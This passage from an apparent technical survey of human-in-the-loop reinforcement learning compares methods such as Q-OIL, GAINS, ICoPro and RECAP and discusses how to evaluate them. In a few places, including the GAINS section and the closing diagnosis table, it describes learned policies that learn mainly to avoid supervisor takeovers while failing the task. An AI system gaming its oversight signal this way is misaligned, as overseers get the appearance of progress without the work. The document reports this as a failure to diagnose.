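The Q-values can also pull the policy towards human actions. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the Q-values near human actions, and Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus $b$ to the reward of every takeover step. Because many takeovers are clumsy, Q-OIL uses them as hints about where to explore.

A plain bonus would revive the problem that HACO solved with a takeover cost, because temporal-difference learning would pass it back to the mistakes that made the person step in. Q-OIL prevents this with two Q-functions. One learns the task value from the reward alone, with the target

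$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big].$$

The other, the optimistic Q-function, includes the bonus but takes the value of the next state from the first:

$$r+b\,I+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $I$ is 1 at takeover steps and 0 elsewhere. The policy maximises the optimistic values. It also has a cloning term on the takeover actions, with a weight of 0.1.

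Suppose again that the learner acts in $s_0$ and $s_1$ and the driver takes over at $s_2$. The state after the takeover has a task value of 0.5, $b$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the learner has adopted the driver's action.

| Action | Task value | Single Q-function with bonus | Q-OIL's optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover action at $s_2$ | 0.495 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Learner's action at $s_1$ | 0.490 | 0.589 | 0.490 |
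| Learner's action at $s_0$ | 0.485 | 0.583 | 0.485 |

If another action at $s_1$ avoids the takeover and is worth 0.55, a learner with a single Q-function would still choose the action that leads to the takeover, while Q-OIL's learner would avoid it. The rejected proposal at $s_2$ appears in neither target, so its value depends on what happens when the learner executes a similar action, as in HIL-SERL and SiLRI.

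Teegavarapu and colleagues illustrated the problem in a 20-by-20 grid where a noisy expert helped the learner towards a goal. With a single Q-function, the bonus spread to every visited state and the learner got stuck. In simulated manipulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but the single-Q-function version failed at the larger ones.

The bonus fades as takeovers become less frequent. Both Q-functions train on steps drawn uniformly from one buffer, so the share of steps with a bonus equals the takeover rate since training began. If people control 2,000 of the first 5,000 steps and none of the next 15,000, that share falls from 40% to 10%. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that the optimistic values approach the task values and leave no lasting bias.

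This holds for actions that the learner later performs without help. If the driver has executed the swerve 10 times and the learner 90 times, its average bonus is a tenth of $b$. But an action that only the driver ever performed keeps the whole bonus, because every stored copy includes it. In the earlier example, the swerve had a value of 0.55 and the gentle left 0.61. With the bonus of 0.025 that the researchers used in simulation, the learner would still choose the gentle left. With the 0.1 they used on a two-armed robot, it would choose the swerve, whose value would rise to 0.65. The learner therefore chooses an alternative to such a human action only if the alternative's value is higher by more than the bonus. The cloning term doesn't fade as the learner repeats an action, because it samples only takeover steps and its weight stays constant.

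Four participants supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, Lift and Can, for 48 runs in total. Training lasted 8,000 steps on Lift and 12,000 on Can. Q-OIL had the highest success rate on both tasks. HG-DAgger made some progress but fell short, which Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute to it copying poor takeovers. RLIF and HIL-SERL's algorithm failed to learn within the available steps, and HIL-SERL's algorithm also needed far more help from the participants. Because the runs were short, they show which methods learn quickly from people but not which would be best after several hours.

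A single supervisor trained a real robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30% less human effort. It also completed 90% more tasks per 1,000 steps on average. The tests used only 10 to 20 episodes per policy.

For the two-arm tasks, the researchers adapted a large pretrained policy with 25 demonstrations and then froze it. The learner added small corrections to the frozen policy's actions. The alternative method, BC+RL, combines cloning of takeovers with off-policy learning and is Q-OIL with a bonus of 0.

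| Task | BC+RL success | Q-OIL success | BC+RL takeover rate | Q-OIL takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a bag's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both methods learned the first half of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the tube, and differed clearly only on the second half. The bottle results come from 30 test episodes and the coffee results from 10, so the difference on the coffee task is only four episodes. The comparison isolates the effect of the bonus well, but training runs with a person in the loop can vary widely, and these figures don't show by how much.

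### Combining success with a penalty for takeovers

Zhang and colleagues' GAINS keeps RLIF's penalty of −1 on the step before a takeover and adds a reward of 10 for success. It stores takeover actions in the buffers as ordinary experience, applies no cloning loss, and again does not use the proposed action at the takeover step.

Zhang and colleagues trained RLIF on a simulated cabinet-opening task, both in its original form and with the success reward plus a penalty for safety violations. The two versions performed similarly for 3,000 steps, but then the original deteriorated rapidly. They attribute this to the original version learning mainly to avoid takeovers, as in the lander example.

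The same action may still lead to a penalty in one episode and success in the next, because operators vary in when they take over. An ordinary Q-value averages these outcomes, whereas GAINS learns a range of quantiles for the return. To counter overestimation, it discards the highest estimates when computing its training targets. When the robot acts, it samples several candidate actions and picks the one with the highest average over the lower quantiles.

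Suppose one action returns 8 half the time and −1 otherwise, while another always returns 3. The first has the higher mean, 3.5, but the lower half of its returns averages −1, so GAINS chooses the second. This makes the learner cautious during training. When GAINS used only the lowest tenth of the quantiles, learning slowed noticeably, and when it used nearly all of them, the robot took more unreliable actions.

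On the hardest simulated task, pushing three boxes to their targets, GAINS reached 94% success, which Zhang and colleagues report as 44% above RLIF and 67% above HIL-SERL. Its overall success rate was 22% higher than RLIF's, and RLIF also had the success reward in these comparisons. On the box task, removing the cautious action selection lowered success by 13.4% and added an average of 28 safety violations during training.

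In the simulated tasks, people decided only when to take over, and trained experts supplied the actions. For the box task and a rope-straightening task, the expert was a policy trained with GAINS on a more detailed reward. The simulations therefore tested inconsistently timed takeovers with competent corrections. On a real arm, where people also supplied the actions, GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug with over 90% success in 35 to 60 minutes, and it completed both tasks in fewer steps than the human demonstrations.

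### When the reward is imperfect too

All these methods assume that the success signal is correct. Even a classifier with 95% precision can produce many false results during training, and SiLRI's operators correct the classifier's mistakes as they go. In other tasks, a designer can write only a rough reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents ICoPro, an earlier method that combines such a reward with corrections that may also be wrong.

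Its corrections are not takeovers. A person looks at a recorded stretch of behaviour, picks a step and names a better action. The learner's action has already run, so its outcome is known and the correction's is not, the reverse of a takeover log. Temporal-difference learning can therefore use the learner's action directly, while the correction $a_h$ enters through a margin loss:

$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+m(a)\big]-Q(s,a_h),$$

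where $m(a)$ is 0 for the corrected action and a positive constant for every other. If the driver's left has a value of 0.5, the hard right 0.6 and a gentle left 0.3, a margin of 0.2 gives a loss of $0.8-0.5=0.3$. The loss disappears once the driver's action leads every alternative by at least 0.2.

ICoPro first trains on the corrections alone until the Q-function reproduces most of them, then trains on the margin loss and the rewards together. In the second phase, it also uses the highest-valued actions from a slightly older copy of the network as labels in states without corrections. This stabilizes training and reduces the number of corrections needed. Unlike SiLRI's multiplier, the margin loss continues to apply wherever there is a label, so an action better than the labeled one must yield enough reward to outweigh the loss.

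The main experiments used trained programs as labellers, which corrected at most 1% of the steps. In the Atari game Boxing, ICoPro scored 61.5, close to its labeller's 66.1. Learning from the reward alone scored 2.0, and a version of HG-DAgger that used only the corrections scored 25.0. In Seaquest, the reward helped ICoPro score 1,275, above its labeller's 1,072. ICoPro could also do significantly better than labellers whose corrections were random half the time.

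The same tests included PVP, adapted to labels added afterwards. Adding the game's reward raised PVP's score from 7.8 to 13.4 in Boxing but lowered it from 1,686 to 920 in Ms. Pac-Man. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between PVP's fixed targets and the scale of the reward, which may also have hurt PVP in its own driving tests. A margin only requires one action to be valued above another, so it fits more easily with whatever values the rewards produce.

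In a small test with real people, a simulated car learned from 500 corrections and a reward that only penalised crashes. It crashed in 22% of episodes, while a car trained by behavioural cloning on the same corrections crashed in 41% and drove slightly more slowly.

### Large pretrained policies

The Q-learning methods above adjust the policy by following the gradient of the Q-value, which is difficult with the largest vision-language-action models because of how they generate movements. In $\pi^*_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) use a method called RECAP to turn the problem back into supervised learning. People label each episode as a success or failure, and a value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.

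RECAP then scores each of the robot's actions by its advantage, the difference between what followed and what the value function had predicted. For example, if the value function predicts 100 more steps and 85 remain after ten steps, the advantage is +5. If 100 still remain, it is −10. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" as an additional input, and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The model trains on all of them, but at run time the system always supplies the positive text so that the model does not repeat the poor actions.

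RECAP makes an exception for human corrections, which it always labels positive, whatever their estimated advantage. Amin and colleagues say that this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections. The takeovers that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded give reason to doubt that experts do. If the robot later finds a faster action than the human's correction in the same situation, both actions carry the positive label, so the model may still sometimes produce the slower one. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, keeps this rule.

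Amin and colleagues don't expect corrections to be enough. Taking over disrupts the robot's movement, even experts vary in quality, and a person can't easily improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. They use takeovers to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find alone. The robot then refines its behavior through its own practice.

The robots learned to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, and one made espresso for 13 hours. On the espresso task and the most varied laundry task, practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations.

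It is unclear how much of this improvement came from takeovers. For the boxes, each of two rounds combined 600 autonomous attempts with 360 that included takeovers, and successes per hour doubled overall. For T-shirts and shorts, the robot practised without any takeovers, and successes per hour still rose by 50%. In another laundry test, also without takeovers, the robot folded a shirt with the collar facing up in 97% of trials after two rounds of 600 attempts. Unlike the HIL-SERL experiments, none of these compared training with and without corrections on the same task.

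## Testing the trained policy and comparing methods

During training, the intervener prevents many of the failures that would expose a weak policy, so for a fair test, the policy should be run without the intervener. To interpret the result, we also need to know how well the intervener does the task alone and how much work the training took.

### Designing the test

When Peng and colleagues tested PVP4Real in simulation, they paused training every 200 steps, switched off the expert and let the learner drive 100 times in scenes it had not trained on. They counted arrivals, crashes and road departures separately, and repeated the whole training run eight times.

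Reporting the best score from frequent tests tends to overstate a policy's success rate. Testing every 200 steps over 40,000 steps gives 200 scores, each from only 100 drives. If the policy's true success rate were 80% throughout, the highest score would still probably be about 90% by chance. A team can avoid this by deciding in advance to report the final policy's score, or by choosing a checkpoint on one set of scenes and reporting its score on another.

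Safety figures are hard to interpret without success rates. When Li and colleagues changed HACO to penalize every takeover equally, the car never left its starting point but had fewer violations per drive than with the full method (0.42 compared with 0.79). Success rates can also mislead, since PVP's includes drives with a crash. The share of drives that reach the destination without a violation reflects both safety and success.

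The intervener should take the same test as the trained policy, using the same controls as during training. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, HACO reached 48% success at wiping a table and 15% at fitting a ring over a peg. The trained policies that supervised it reached 84% and 60%, so a weak intervener doesn't fully explain HACO's low score on the ring task. The controls matter because someone who drives well with a steering wheel may be clumsy with a gamepad. Peng and colleagues tested PVP with three devices but give a human score only in the keyboard comparison, so we can't tell whether the driver's performance explains why PVP did slightly worse with the wheel.

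Human effort has several parts, which can change by different amounts. When Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle in a bag, the person took over 36 times with BC+RL and 17 times with Q-OIL, or 53% fewer. The share of steps under human control fell by only 28%, from 25.2% to 18.1%. Watching also takes time, as in HACO, where the supervisor drove for about a quarter of the 50-minute session but had to pay attention throughout.

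Demonstrations recorded before training also count as human data. In the HACO experiments, HG-DAgger and IWR each needed 30,000 steps of these demonstrations, while HACO needed none. Li and colleagues had found that 10,000 or 20,000 steps were too few to teach the two methods basic driving.

People also improve with practice and get tired, which may help or hurt the method they try last. As precautions, the researchers in the PVP study randomised the order of methods, tasks and devices, and participants had to complete at least ten successful episodes before the main experiments. Participants also rested for at least three hours between experiments.

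### Why a falling takeover rate is weak evidence

The number of takeovers depends on the supervisor as well as the learner. Suppose the learner makes ten mistakes per drive throughout training. If the driver responds to nine of them at first and five later, takeovers fall by 44% even though the learner hasn't improved. The driver may respond to fewer mistakes because they are tired, trust the car more, or react too slowly to take the wheel before some mistakes are over.

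Li and colleagues warn that frequent demands can exhaust a supervisor and lead to late or incorrect feedback. PVP assumes the supervisor stays attentive throughout. The supervisor's growing trust in the policy is also a plausible concern, but these driving studies did not measure it.

The takeover rate also depends on how difficult the situation is. In the real-vehicle training described in *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), takeovers became less frequent between 10,000 and 40,000 steps. At around 50,000 steps, the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and the rate rose sharply before falling again. The rise did not mean that the policy had got worse, and easier roads could have lowered the rate without any learning.

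A method with a lower takeover rate during training does not necessarily produce a better policy. Huang and colleagues measured takeover rates of 0.2 for HAIM-DRL and 0.3 for HACO after 20,000 steps, but the final policies had almost the same success rate. PVP without balanced sampling used less than half as much human control as the full method and performed much worse.

A falling takeover rate is more convincing if the team also counts the mistakes that the supervisor let pass. The team could check whether the supervisor's standards or reactions had changed by showing them the same recorded drives at the start and end of training. Even with both checks, the team still needs to test the policy without the supervisor.

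### HACO's conflicting scores

HACO succeeded in 83% of test drives in its own paper and 13.9% in the PVP paper. Both papers used MetaDrive, and three of HACO's authors also worked on PVP. The HAIM-DRL paper, from a different team, also reports 83% for HACO.

| | HACO paper | HAIM-DRL paper | PVP paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control device | Steering wheel | Steering wheel | Keyboard |
| Training steps | 30,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
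| Steps under human control | 8,300 | 8,400 | 19,200 |
| Supervisor | One person per experiment | One driver with seven years' experience | One person per experiment |
| Runs | 3 | 3 | 1, judging by the missing spread |
| Checkpoint | Not specified | Described as the maximum at the last checkpoint | Best |
| Human driver's success | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| HACO's success | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.139 |

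Some of these differences can't explain the lower score. The PVP experiment had more training steps and more human control, and reporting the best checkpoint can only raise a score. The variation between HACO's original three runs was also far too small to explain the gap, though it may not reflect how much results vary between people, devices or versions of the code.

Peng and colleagues' only explanation for HACO's varying results is that some control devices, such as the gamepad, invite extreme inputs. This fits the order of their scores, which rose from gamepad to keyboard to wheel. It doesn't explain why HACO with a wheel scored 0.355 in their experiment and 0.83 in the original one. In their public HACO code, Li and colleagues offer the keyboard as a substitute for the wheel and don't warn of worse results.

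The training settings differed too. The original experiment used a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 1,024 steps, while the PVP paper lists 0.0003 and 128 for HACO. The "CQL loss temperature", a setting for HACO's comparison loss, was 10 in the original experiment and 1 in the later one. Supervision style may also have contributed to the gap, because HACO's success fell to 0.40 in its own paper when the driver took over rarely and for long stretches. None of these papers tests whether the settings or the supervision caused the gap, and the instructions published with the two code releases don't explain it either.

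Results for other methods also vary between papers. HG-DAgger's success rate was about 0.04 in the HACO, HAIM-DRL and PVP papers but 0.30 in *From Learning to Mastery*. IWR's ranged from 0.465 to 0.70 across the same four papers. PVP, IWR and HG-DAgger ranked in the same order in both papers that tested all three, but HACO outperformed IWR in the HACO paper and did worse than IWR in the PVP paper.

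Some papers report identical results, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* gives the same HG-DAgger results as *From Learning to Mastery*, including the number of human steps and the average return, so the two papers probably report the same experiment. The PVP paper also gives the same SAC results as the HACO paper, but its HACO results come from a new experiment.

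A team comparing a new method with HACO should first try to reproduce the published 0.83 with the original device and settings. If it succeeds, it can then change only the device. If it fails, a low score for HACO in its comparison may be due to the setup rather than the method.

### Simulated interveners can change the ranking

Replacing people with a program makes experiments cheaper and easier to repeat, but the choice of program can affect which method performs best. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared three programs. The first tends to take over when the robot has recently lost progress, following the model they had fitted to people's behaviour. The second takes over in response to a poor current action, and the third takes over at random, at the average human rate. All three make corrections using a partly trained policy that succeeds about 50% to 70% of the time.

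Takeovers that responded to single actions helped HG-DAgger, but HIL-SERL's algorithm did better when takeovers were random. When the simulated intervener gave perfect corrections, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive, but with weaker corrections Q-OIL was the best method. A test with a near-perfect expert may therefore make imitation look better than it would with ordinary people.

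To see which program best matched real supervision, the researchers used the results of the four participants who had supervised six methods in simulation. They ranked the methods by final success rate and compared this order with the order under each program, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of methods and $d$ the difference between a method's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. The progress-based program scored 1.0, higher than the other two.

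This agreement is unlikely to be pure luck, since only one of the 720 possible orders of six methods matches perfectly. But the measure is coarse with so few methods. If two neighbouring methods swap places, the sum of $d^2$ is 2 and the correlation drops to 0.94, so whether the match is perfect can depend on one close result.

Three of the six methods are also versions of the same algorithm: Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its cloning term, and BC+RL, which is Q-OIL without its bonus. The comparison is therefore less varied than one between six separate methods. RLIF and HIL-SERL's algorithm both failed to learn in the time available, so their order may depend on very small differences. Four participants are too few to show how much the ranking of the methods would change with other supervisors. The test tasks came from Robomimic, the same set of tasks that the researchers had used to fit the progress-based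 model.

The result is a good reason to prefer the progress-based program for similar simulated tasks, but a team working on a driving task or with a different robot would need to check the ranking again with real people.

### Checking whether a difference could be chance

Small tests can produce large differences by chance. On the coffee-pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 test episodes and BC+RL in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the 10 successes were distributed at random among the 20 episodes.

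There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten episodes succeed. In 14,400 of them, exactly seven successes go to Q-OIL:

$$\binom{10}{7}\binom{10}{3}=120\times120=14{,}400 .$$

Eight, nine and ten successes add 2,025, 100 and 1, for a total of 16,526. BC+RL could have had an equally large lead, so we double the result:

$$p=\frac{2\times16{,}526}{184{,}756}\approx0.18 .$$

If the two policies were equally good, a gap this large would appear about 18% of the time, which is too often to conclude that Q-OIL's policy was better. With the same success rates over 20 episodes each, it would appear about 3% of the time.

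The result is much clearer on the bottle task, where Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 episodes and BC+RL in none ($p$ of about 0.000006). Chance in the test episodes can't reasonably explain that difference.

Even this result compares only two trained policies. Another training run of either method, with different takeovers, could produce a better or worse policy, and more test episodes of the same two policies wouldn't reveal that variation. To compare methods, a team needs to repeat training and treat each run as one result. With three runs per method, a rank test can't give a two-sided $p$ below 0.1, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With four runs per method, the minimum is about 0.03. Having the same people supervise both methods in random order also helps keep differences between supervisors from distorting the comparison.

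### Finding the cause of a failure

Testing a policy without the human or shield can show that it fails, but the same failure may have several causes. The table lists likely causes of five common problems and how to check for each cause.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is safe only with the supervisor present | Training gives high values to steps that lead to a takeover, or a safety filter hides unsafe proposals | Inspect the values just before takeovers. Log the proposals that the filter blocks. Retrain with a cost for takeovers or corrections. |
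| The policy never moves | Late takeovers cause penalties for correct actions, or the data contain too few examples of pulling away | Compare the penalised steps with a recording of the drive. Retrain without the penalty, or with a smaller one when the two actions are similar. Count the starting manoeuvres in the training batches. |
| The policy drives too cautiously | The supervisor mostly intervenes to brake, and nothing in the training objective discourages delay | Compare the policy's speed with the supervisor's own. Count how many takeovers slow the car down and how many speed it up. |
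| The policy forgets rare manoeuvres | The learner's own steps greatly outnumber the relevant takeover steps | Test each manoeuvre separately throughout training. Retrain with equal samples from the takeover steps and the learner's own steps. |
| The policy avoids takeovers but doesn't do the task | The supervisor allows behaviour that makes no progress, and the learner has no task reward or useful prior policy | Plot task success alongside the takeover rate. Look for hovering, waiting or circling. Retrain with a success reward or a prior policy cloned from full demonstrations. |
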